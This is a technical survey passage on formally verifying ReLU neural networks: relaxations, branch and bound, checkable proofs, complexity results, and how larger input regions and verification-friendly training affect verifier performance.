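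The triangle is the tightest convex shape that relates a ReLU's output to its pre-activation alone. A relaxation can be tighter if it also uses the individual inputs to the pre-activation. In the two-ReLU network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ holds everywhere on the square, because x₁ and x₂ are at most 1. Adding this inequality gives f ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1 − x₂ = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum, without a split. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter inequalities for individual neurons and reports that they substantially improve verification.

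Other methods relax several ReLUs jointly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed that even relaxing whole layers at once, with unlimited computing power, can't give exact bounds for every network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) had already proved that relaxing ReLUs one at a time can't give exact bounds even for networks that compute the larger of two numbers.

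Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex set that contains these two points must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The output at (1, 1) would be 0, while the true minimum is 1. Any relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, and cannot prove, for instance, that the output always exceeds 0.5.

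Multiplying the output weights by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large. The result extends to relaxations that span several layers, as long as they cover no more than a fixed fraction of the network's depth. This is because inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged separates the two parts of the network whose connection matters. A relaxation of the entire network would be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

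Mao and colleagues give two remedies. One rewrites the network as an equivalent one with extra neurons that carry a copy of the input through every layer. The last layer then has the information needed to exclude points such as (1, 1), and the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact. This takes only polynomially many extra neurons, but the relaxation may be intractable to compute, so the remedy is not yet a practical algorithm.

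The other remedy is to partition the input region into convex pieces, each of which stays convex as it passes through the layers. This takes at most as many pieces as there are activation patterns in the region. Relaxations that treat ReLUs one at a time need at least that many pieces to compute exact bounds. Joint relaxations can therefore reduce the number of pieces, but splitting is still necessary.

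### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with the cheap relaxation and splits only where the result is too loose. To prove that f(x) > 0 over a region, a typical verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It computes bounds on every pre-activation and a lower bound on f. If the lower bound is positive, the proof is complete.
2. It searches for a counterexample, usually with a fast attack. If it finds an input with f(x) ≤ 0, the property is false and the search ends.
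3. It picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. That ReLU is linear in both.
4. It computes a new lower bound for each subproblem. The added constraint can also tighten the bounds on other neurons and make some of their ReLUs stable.
5. It discards, or prunes, every subproblem with a positive lower bound and returns to step 3 with the rest.

The process ends when no subproblem is left or the verifier finds a counterexample. It must end eventually because a subproblem in which every ReLU is fixed is a linear program with an exact answer. To prove f ≤ 2.2 in the earlier example, the verifier would compute lower bounds on the minimum of 2.2 − f over the square. The first lower bound is −0.3. After one split, the bound is 0.2 in both halves, which completes the proof.

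Bunel and colleagues showed that two early verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of this procedure. They also proposed recomputing all the bounds after each split. Together, their improvements made verification almost a hundred times faster than the previous best method. A verifier can also branch by cutting the input region into smaller boxes, which works best when few inputs vary.

Pruning can greatly reduce the work. With 30 unstable ReLUs there are about 1.07 billion patterns, but closing a subproblem after three splits settles 2²⁷, or 134 million, of them at once. In the best case for a search that splits on all 30 ReLUs, one half closes after every split, leaving only 31 subproblems to settle.

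Such savings are common for several reasons. The lower bound only has to be positive, so a loose relaxation can be enough to prove a property that holds with a wide margin. A few ReLUs often account for most of the error, and some activation patterns are impossible because their constraints contradict each other. The savings also depend on which ReLUs are split. Wang and colleagues tested one rule that estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound, and another that also tries out the most promising candidates before choosing.

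A larger region weakens pruning in three ways. More ReLUs are unstable, so the tree can grow deeper. Each triangle is larger, so the bounds are looser and subproblems close later. Adding inputs also cannot raise the true minimum of f, and if the minimum falls, there is less margin to absorb the error in the bounds. The number of subproblems can therefore rise much faster than the number of unstable ReLUs.

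Recent tools are designed to get more information from each subproblem. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix et al., 2024) reuses the results of pruned branches. Let δᵢ be 1 if ReLU i is on and 0 if it is off. If the verifier prunes a subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off, no counterexample can have both off, so it can add the inequality δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1 to the rest of the search. This can tighten the bounds even in branches where the verifier has split neither ReLU.

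*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a similar technique to α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers. The technique tries ReLU settings in advance and records what they imply about other ReLUs. On image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, it increased the number of properties proved and reduced the average time on all four benchmarks. The trials took between 0.2% and 6% of the total running time.

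Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still combined fast linear bounds with branch and bound in the 2026 competition, and added inequalities like those of Zhou and colleagues. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. That is a large constant factor, but 15 more levels of splitting would offset it, since each level doubles the number of subproblems and 2¹⁵ is about 33,000.

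### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier may wrongly report a property as proved because of a bug or rounding error. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified the Marabou verifier to also write out a proof that a simpler program can check.

The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf lists coefficients that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. In the example, proving f ≤ 2.2 on the square takes two leaves. A counterexample in the "on" case would satisfy 2x₁ > 2.2, which contradicts x₁ ≤ 1. In the "off" case it would satisfy x₁ + x₂ > 2.2, which contradicts the sum of x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. The checker confirms that each split covers both signs and that every leaf contains a valid contradiction. The proof grows with the search tree because a counterexample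 could be in any leaf, so none can be skipped.

Isac and colleagues applied this to four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, so pruning worked very well, but it is still a long proof for a small network. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding, but a more precise solver confirmed each of them in under 20 seconds.

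Proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derives along the way. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) counted leaves and lemmas together in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Proofs for ACAS Xu averaged about 302,000 entries, and 57 of the 180 queries exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit. Removing unnecessary lemmas reduced the average to about 53,000. The simplest version of their method eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of properties proved from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

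In the same experiments, proofs for an MNIST classifier with 1,750 ReLUs averaged about 49,000 entries before any reduction. That is a sixth of the ACAS Xu average, even though the MNIST network has almost six times as many ReLUs. The MNIST queries asked about local robustness, while the ACAS Xu properties cover much larger boxes of flight situations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differ in many other ways, the researchers divided each MNIST query into nine easier ones, and both averages leave out queries that some versions of the tool failed to solve.

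A more compact format might shorten many proofs, but probably not all of them. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out that if every true property had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Whether they are equal is a major open question, and most experts expect them to differ.

### What NP-hardness means for trained networks

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this region contain a counterexample?" is in NP because a counterexample is easy to check. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the complementary problem, proving that every input satisfies a property, is coNP-complete. Neither problem has a polynomial-time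 algorithm unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

Hardness proofs work by building networks that encode other hard problems. A common choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has the form "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", possibly with some variables negated. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an encoding with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The inputs range over [0, 1], where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", the network computes

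⅔ [ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓)

The result is ⅓ if at least one variable is true, and 0 if all are false. Values between 0 and 1 never raise the maximum. At (½, ½, ½), for example, the result is −1/6. Adding up the results for m clauses gives a network whose maximum over the box is (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Proving that the output stays below m/3 is therefore equivalent to proving that no assignment satisfies the whole formula.

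All four ReLUs for this clause are unstable over the unit box, but they are all stable over a ball of radius 0.1 around the point (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), where a single linear formula describes the output. The encoding works only if the region is large enough to contain all the true-or-false assignments.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, any fast relaxation must therefore be very loose for some networks. They also prove that listing all the linear pieces is essentially the best method in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

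Narrow networks can be hard to verify too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. The construction encodes all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables in the digits of a single number. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time.

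These results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every query, and the proofs use networks built to be hard to verify. Training may produce networks with a very different structure. A query with few unstable ReLUs is easy however large the network is.

### Random noise does not remove the hardness

The hard networks might depend on exact coincidences among their weights that real networks would never have. There is a precedent in the simplex method for linear programming, which can take exponential time on specially built problems but takes polynomial expected time after small random changes to their numbers. Smoothed analysis, the method behind this result, starts from the worst possible problem and averages only over the random changes.

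Soltanalian showed in July 2026 that such noise does not make exact verification easy in general. The theorem covers networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and is then rounded. If a sound and complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, randomised algorithms could solve all problems in NP in polynomial time, which most experts consider very unlikely. The result holds even when the network has one hidden layer with at most three inputs to each neuron and the input region is the unit box.

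The proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is very likely to stay below this margin. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.0004 because every formula in the proof has at least 64 clauses. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore tell the two cases apart almost every time.

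Soltanalian states that the theorem concerns worst-case starting networks and does not predict how long a verifier will take on networks trained on real data. The noise affects only the network's parameters, while the input box and the threshold stay fixed. Fast algorithms are still possible for networks with special architectures, a fixed number of inputs, wide margins produced by training, or a limited number of unstable ReLUs.

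## What happens in experiments when only the region is enlarged?

In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the input region by enlarging it while keeping the network and the verifier fixed. They tested image classifiers ranging from small MNIST networks to VGG19, a large network for photographs. They concluded that the size of the input region affected verifier performance more than any other factor, although most earlier work had concentrated on the size of the network.

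### The ImageStar experiments of 2020

An ImageStar describes a set of images as one central image plus a weighted sum of other images, with linear limits on the weights. The verifier passes this set through the network layer by layer. In exact mode, it splits the set in two at each unstable ReLU and processes both parts. In approximate mode, it keeps a single set and bounds each unstable ReLU with a triangle relaxation.

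The MNIST tests used 100 correctly classified digits. In each digit, Tran and colleagues selected the pixels whose brightness was at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, and let each one take any value between 0 and δ times its original brightness. With d = 240, an average of 25 pixels per image varied. Raising δ from 0.005 to 0.015 widened the range of the brightest pixels from about 1.3 to 3.8 brightness levels. Each larger region contained the smaller ones, so any property that held at δ = 0.015 also held at the two lower values.

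The table shows results at d = 240 for the medium-sized of three networks. The polytope method, DeepPoly, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, much as CROWN does. The ImageStar columns show results for its approximate mode.

| δ | Polytope: proved | Polytope: time | ImageStar: proved | ImageStar: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 69% | 302 s | 90% | 103 s |
| 0.01 | 49% | 1,451 s | 89% | 705 s |
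| 0.015 | 38% | 3,148 s | 88% | 2,462 s |

At δ = 0.015, the polytope method left 62 images unproved. ImageStar proved 88, so at least 50 of those 62 failures came from loose bounds rather than real misclassifications. ImageStar could still prove nearly all the same images as the region grew, but took 24 times as long. On the largest of the three networks, the polytope method ran out of memory at δ = 0.01, while ImageStar proved 99% of the images at all three values of δ.

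For VGG16 and VGG19, the region was a very short line segment. Tran and colleagues took a photograph of a bell pepper, added a percentage of a perturbation that fools the network, and let that percentage vary slightly. For VGG19 with 50% of the perturbation added, doubling the length of the segment from δ = 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the time for exact analysis from 234 to 1,770 seconds. At other percentages, the time for VGG19 grew by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For VGG16, it stayed between 64 and 68 seconds in every test. A longer segment takes longer to analyze only if it crosses additional boundaries where the network switches from one linear piece to another, which probably explains the uneven results.

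Tran and colleagues wrote that all methods, including their own, could handle large networks only when the input set was small. Larger sets took more time and memory and gave looser bounds. Approximate mode avoids the repeated splitting, but each unstable ReLU adds another image to the set's description. If 100 ReLUs in the first layer of VGG19 are unstable, storing the set takes about 2.4 gigabytes. Two entrants in the 2025 verification competition, NNV and nnenum, still used ImageStar methods (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

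### Newer verifiers at larger radii

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from the research literature. The queries covered 100 images per network and nine ℓ∞ radii between 0.004 and 0.04, and each query had a one-hour time limit. At a radius of 0.012, about three brightness levels, α,β-CROWN ran out of time or memory on only 2 of 2,500 queries about MNIST ReLU networks, although other errors stopped another 251.

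König also tested a radius of 0.2 with VeriNet and nnenum, two verifiers that run on CPUs. Together, they ran out of time or memory on 1,447 of 5,000 attempts at a radius of 0.012 and on 2,971 of 5,000 at 0.2. The ranking of the verifiers also changed with the radius. Marabou solved far fewer MNIST queries than most of the other verifiers at small radii, but matched or outperformed some of them at large radii.

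The best way to split a problem can also depend on the radius. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* considers properties that compare a network's outputs on two related inputs. A verifier can split each of the two runs separately or split on the relation between them. On a CIFAR network, splitting the runs separately worked better when the inputs were very close together. The two methods performed about equally at a distance of 2/256, and splitting on the relation worked better at 3/256, where the bounds were wider.

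*FocusBranch* (2026) reports a decline for a different kind of region, in which a limited number of pixels (the radius) can change by any amount. This region is a union of boxes, one for each choice of pixels, and a 784-pixel image has about 80 million choices of three pixels and 320 trillion choices of six. The table shows the results for 100 images on one network with 512 neurons. The experiment skipped an image once the radius reached that of a known counterexample.

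| Pixels that can change | Skipped | Proved | Not proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 | 10.1 s |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 | 17.8 s |
| 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 | 53.7 s |

The share of attempted images that the verifier proved fell from 100% to 63%. Some of the 17 unproved images at the largest radius may have counterexamples that nobody has found, so the verifier's limits may not explain the whole decline. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* addresses this uncertainty by constructing queries whose correct answers are known in advance. These queries exposed a bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

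### What a longer time limit achieves

A verifier that fails on a larger region only because it runs out of time might succeed with a longer limit. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports results for α,β-CROWN on seven networks with limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds per image. The table counts an image as undecided if the verifier did not prove it robust within 2,000 seconds and an attack found no counterexample.

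| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Proved in 10 s | Proved in 30 s | Proved in 2,000 s | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 0.026 | 33% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 46% | 49% | 50% | 46% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 0.026 | 23% | 28% | 28% | 58% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 35% | 36% | 37% | 54% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 41% | 43% | 44% | 50% |
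| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 2/255 | 34% | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR ResNet | 107,496 | 8/255 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

On the first six networks, making the time limit 200 times as long added between 2 and 8 percentage points. On four of these networks, most of the gain came within the first 30 seconds, and on MNIST 8×100 the remaining time added nothing.

Liao and colleagues explain that the number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time limit, while the number it needs to process grows exponentially with search depth. If each level doubles the work, a time limit 200 times as long allows fewer than eight more levels.

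König's collection also included an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. α,β-CROWN had almost no trouble with time or memory on any of König's MNIST networks at a radius of 0.012. In the other study, it left half of the images undecided at 0.026 on a network of the same shape. The larger radius is a likely reason, although the two studies also differed in their images, software versions and time limits.

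The total number of ReLUs did not predict well how hard a network was to verify. Verification left 50% of images undecided for the network with 500 ReLUs, and none for the one with more than 107,000. The larger network's training had made it easy to verify, but it classified only 29% of images correctly.

Changing the method can help more than allowing more time. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, nnenum verified 49% of images on MNIST 5×100, compared with 40% for α,β-CROWN, but averaged almost 5,000 seconds per image. Liao and colleagues developed a hybrid that runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then solves many small mixed-integer programs, each of which treats only a few important ReLUs exactly. On the six difficult networks, it reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15%, averaging about 46 to 420 seconds per image.

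### Adding unstable ReLUs without changing the function

A larger region makes more ReLUs unstable, widens the relaxations of those already unstable, and can bring the property closer to failing. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, separated the first effect from the other two with a program called ReluSplitter, which turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. The region and the property also stay the same, so the correct answer does too.

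Suppose a ReLU's pre-activation z is always positive and lies between l and u. ReluSplitter picks a number τ between l and u and, in the simplest case, replaces ReLU(z) with

ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ)

If z is above τ, the first inner ReLU gives z − τ and the second gives 0. If z is below τ, the first gives 0 and the second gives τ − z. The sum inside the outer ReLU is z in both cases, so the output is unchanged. But z − τ can be negative or positive within the region, so both inner ReLUs are unstable.

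In Li and Nguyen's example, x₁ lies in [1, 4] and x₂ in [1, 2]. The ReLU of x₁ + x₂ + 1 is stable because its pre-activation lies in [3, 7]. With τ = 4.5, the two new pre-activations lie in [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5], so both of their ReLUs are unstable. The network goes from two unstable ReLUs to four, which raises the number of conceivable activation patterns from 4 to 16.

The change also loosens the triangle relaxation. When z = 4.5, both inner ReLUs return 0, but the relaxation allows each to return up to 1.5 × 2.5/4 ≈ 0.94. A verifier that relaxes them separately would therefore allow any output between about 3.56 and 5.44, whereas it could represent the original ReLU exactly.

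Since ReluSplitter also makes a network larger, Li and Nguyen built a baseline with the same added neurons but no extra instability. They started from queries that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and tripled the time limit for both modified versions. The table shows results for 41 queries about fully connected MNIST networks. A time of 2 means the modified query took twice as long as the original on average.

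| Verifier | Solved before | Solved after | Baseline: relative time | ReluSplitter: relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 41 | 38 | 1.07 | 12.6 |
| Marabou | 41 | 28 | 0.77 | 6.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 41 | 41 | 1.11 | 6.4 |
| nnenum | 41 | 40 | 1.58 | 7.5 |

The larger network alone had little effect on the time, while the unstable ReLUs increased it several-fold. These are averages, and individual queries varied widely. For α,β-CROWN, the median query took only 10% longer, but the worst took about 150 times as long. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to very easy queries, for which starting the program takes most of the time. The time limit cuts off the longest runs, so the true slowdown may be greater.

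In a follow-up test, 55 modified queries about convolutional networks that had exceeded the time limit with α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT were rerun with 20 minutes each, ten times the limit for the original queries. Only 7 were solved.

On ACAS Xu the effect was much weaker. Marabou took 2.8 times as long on average, but α,β-CROWN was as fast as before, perhaps because these networks have only five inputs and a verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs.

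The baseline is an imperfect control. On some residual networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on the baseline version but solved the version with more unstable ReLUs, so the arrangement of the layers can matter too. The new ReLUs also come in pairs that always have opposite signs, so only two of the four on-off combinations in each pair are possible. ReLUs that become unstable as a region grows don't generally have this structure, so they may affect the search differently. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition still used ReluSplitter to make queries from earlier years harder.

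### Why the hardest radius is rarely the largest

Enlarging a ball can add unstable ReLUs but never remove them, yet the time needed to settle a query can fall. If a ball contains a counterexample, so does every larger ball around the same input, and finding one settles the query.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), goes through the whole sequence as the region grows. Suppose we want to verify that f stays below 2.4 in a ball around (0.75, 0.25).

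| Radius | Unstable ReLUs | True maximum of f | Triangle bound | What settles the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | One linear formula |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.15 | The triangle relaxation |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.45 | Splitting the unstable ReLU |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | The counterexample (1.25, 0.25) |

For radii between 0.25 and 0.5, the true maximum is 1.5 + 2ε and the triangle bound is 1.25 + 3ε. The property holds up to a radius of 0.45, but the relaxation proves it only up to about 0.383. For radii between these two values, a verifier has to split because the error in the bound is larger than the margin by which the property holds. In a large network, the proof can take thousands or millions of splits.

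Just beyond the largest safe radius, a query can still be difficult because the counterexamples may occupy a tiny part of the ball. An attack may miss them, leaving the verifier to search by splitting. Counterexamples usually become easier to find as the radius increases.

For this reason, a verifier can solve a high share of queries without being good at proving properties over large regions. At a radius of 0.012, at least one of König's three GPU verifiers solved 2,364 of 2,500 queries about CIFAR networks with ReLUs, but only 102 of the answers were proofs and the other 2,262 were counterexamples. On the corresponding MNIST networks, 2,180 answers were proofs and 128 were counterexamples.

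The running times fit this explanation. On MNIST, where most properties were true, α,β-CROWN averaged 96 seconds at 0.012 and 148 seconds across all nine radii. On CIFAR, the verifier BaDNB averaged 116 seconds at 0.012 and 100 seconds across all nine. The averages across all nine combine radii above and below 0.012, so they don't show how the time rises and falls for individual images.

### Critical radii

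Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated each image's critical ε, the largest perturbation radius for which the predicted class provably stays correct. The critical ε describes the output of the whole network, unlike the threshold radius at which a single ReLU becomes unstable.

The experiment covered 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A proof at one radius also holds at all smaller ones, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at all larger ones, so the search didn't need to test every radius. It ran two queries at once, at radii that divided the remaining range into three equal parts, and used whichever finished first to narrow the range. On the training images, this took about 12 queries per image on average. If the verifier found a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005, the recorded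 lower bound on the critical radius was 0.003.

They applied this method to 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per query. For 61 of the 2,301 network-image pairs, queries between the largest proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample ran out of time or memory, or failed for another reason. For nearly all the other pairs, they could locate the critical radius to within one step of 0.002. The 61 cases do not show on their own that verifiers are slowest near the critical radius, because the count excludes time-outs at radii that another query settled.

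The critical radii varied widely between images. For 11 of the 12 networks, they were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. A fixed test radius can therefore be far below the critical radius for one image, close to it for another and well above it for a third.

Changing the radius can change which of two networks is more robust. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

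The same image can also have very different critical radii in different networks. Bosman and colleagues measured how similar the order of images by critical radius was between pairs of networks, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, so the image alone does not determine which radii are difficult.

Complete verification required too much computation to produce reliable distributions for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. More queries ended without an answer, which left wider gaps between the largest verified radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample.

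## Can a network be built so that larger balls can be certified?

Training made one of the networks in Liao and colleagues' experiments easy to verify at a radius of 8/255, but the network classified only 29% of images correctly. Other training methods try to make networks easy to verify while losing less accuracy. Some reduce the number of unstable ReLUs or shrink the interval bounds. Another limits how fast the outputs can change with the input, so that a proof doesn't depend on which ReLUs are stable.

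### Penalising unstable ReLUs

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from adversarially trained MNIST networks that were almost impossible to verify. At ε = 0.1, an exact verifier proved only 19 of 100 images with up to an hour for each. Penalising the size of the weights and deleting very small ones raised the share to 89%, with a limit of two minutes. They then added a penalty for each ReLU, based on its pre-activation bounds l and u:

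−tanh(1 + lu)

The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic. Their product lu is positive if both bounds have the same sign and negative if the ReLU is unstable. The penalty is close to −1 for the interval [1, 3], about −0.71 for [−0.2, 0.6] and 0.96 for [−1, 3]. Training lowers the sum of these penalties along with the usual classification loss, which pushes the intervals away from zero.

Each row of the table compares a separate pair of networks trained for that radius, one with this penalty and one without. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly.

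| Dataset and radius | Proved without | Proved with | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.5% | 89.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 80.7% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.5% | 45.9% | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.1% | 20.3% | 50.7% | 40.5% |

On MNIST, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A stronger penalty at ε = 0.1 left one network with 16% as many unstable ReLUs and made it 65 times faster to verify, but lowered its clean accuracy by one percentage point.

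The largest gain, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, came with a ten-point drop in clean accuracy. The share of images that withstood an attack also fell, from 31.3% to 26.8%. The network had probably become less robust, but the verifier could finish many more proofs within the time limit.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear units

A linear unit, unlike a stable ReLU, stays linear however large the region becomes. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced some of the ReLUs in an adversarially trained network with units that compute az + b, where z is the pre-activation.

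They scored each ReLU on how many images it was unstable for and on its importance to the output, estimated from gradients. They replaced ReLUs that were often unstable but had little influence, then trained the slopes a, the constants b and the network's other weights further. Deleting a neuron is the special case a = b = 0. Allowing other values gave slightly better results. In one comparison, 50.4% of images were verified instead of 48.4%, and clean accuracy was about a point higher.

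The results below are for one CIFAR-10 architecture, with a separate starting network for each radius and a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Radius | ReLUs replaced | Unstable | Verified | Clean accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 15.9% | 37.4% | 80.0% | 128 s |
| 2/255 | 30% | 7.2% | 49.0% | 77.1% | 65 s |
| 2/255 | 50% | 5.4% | 50.4% | 74.1% | 39 s |
| 2/255 | 80% | 1.9% | 44.4% | 61.2% | 15 s |
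| 8/255 | None | 37.4% | 0.3% | 66.5% | 301 s |
| 8/255 | 30% | 17.5% | 1.1% | 64.5% | 295 s |
| 8/255 | 50% | 12.4% | 4.7% | 58.9% | 258 s |
| 8/255 | 80% | 4.9% | 14.9% | 46.8% | 112 s |

At a radius of 2/255, replacing half of the ReLUs with linear functions gave the highest verified share. Replacing more made verification faster but left the network too simple to classify well. At 8/255, the verified share was still rising when 80% of the ReLUs were linear, although clean accuracy had fallen by 20 points. If every ReLU became linear, the network would be a linear classifier, which is easy to verify at any radius but poor at recognising photographs.

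The method also made a network with 17 million parameters verifiable. The original had so many unstable ReLUs that the verifier ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU. With half of them replaced, the verifier certified 28.3% of images at 2/255, but clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 62.6%.

### Keeping neuron behaviour consistent

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, encourage ReLUs to stay on or off without computing interval bounds. They call a neuron consistent between an image x and a nearby image x′ if its pre-activation has the same sign for both. In its ideal form, the training loss is

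classification loss − β × (the lowest number of consistent neurons for any x′ in the ball)

where β sets the weight of the consistency term. In practice, a short attack searches for an x′ at which consistency is low, and training then adjusts the network to raise it.

A count of matching signs changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. Liu and colleagues replace it with the cosine similarity between each layer's pre-activations at x and x′, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. They give more weight to layers with fewer neurons and add a term that keeps the network's outputs at x and x′ similar.

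Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for the count. The pre-activations (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.998, even though the second neuron has switched. Training therefore does not guarantee stability, and the verifier still has to compute its own bounds.

The next table, unlike the earlier ones, follows the same networks as the ball grows. Each network has about 165,000 parameters and was trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 59.2% for TRADES (a common adversarial training method), 56.0% for the 2018 ReLU-stability penalty and 51.8% for the consistency method. The time limit was 180 seconds for each of 200 images.

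| Radius | Stable ReLUs: TRADES / penalty / consistency | Verified: TRADES / penalty / consistency | Average time: TRADES / penalty / consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79% / 80% / 92% | 46.5% / 48.5% / 42.0% | 14 s / 11 s / 10 s |
| 4/255 | 49% / 51% / 81% | 22.5% / 30.0% / 31.0% | 39 s / 33 s / 18 s |
| 6/255 | 23% / 24% / 68% | 5.0% / 9.0% / 17.0% | 49 s / 55 s / 33 s |
| 8/255 | 10% / 11% / 58% | 1.0% / 1.0% / 7.5% | 46 s / 54 s / 34 s |

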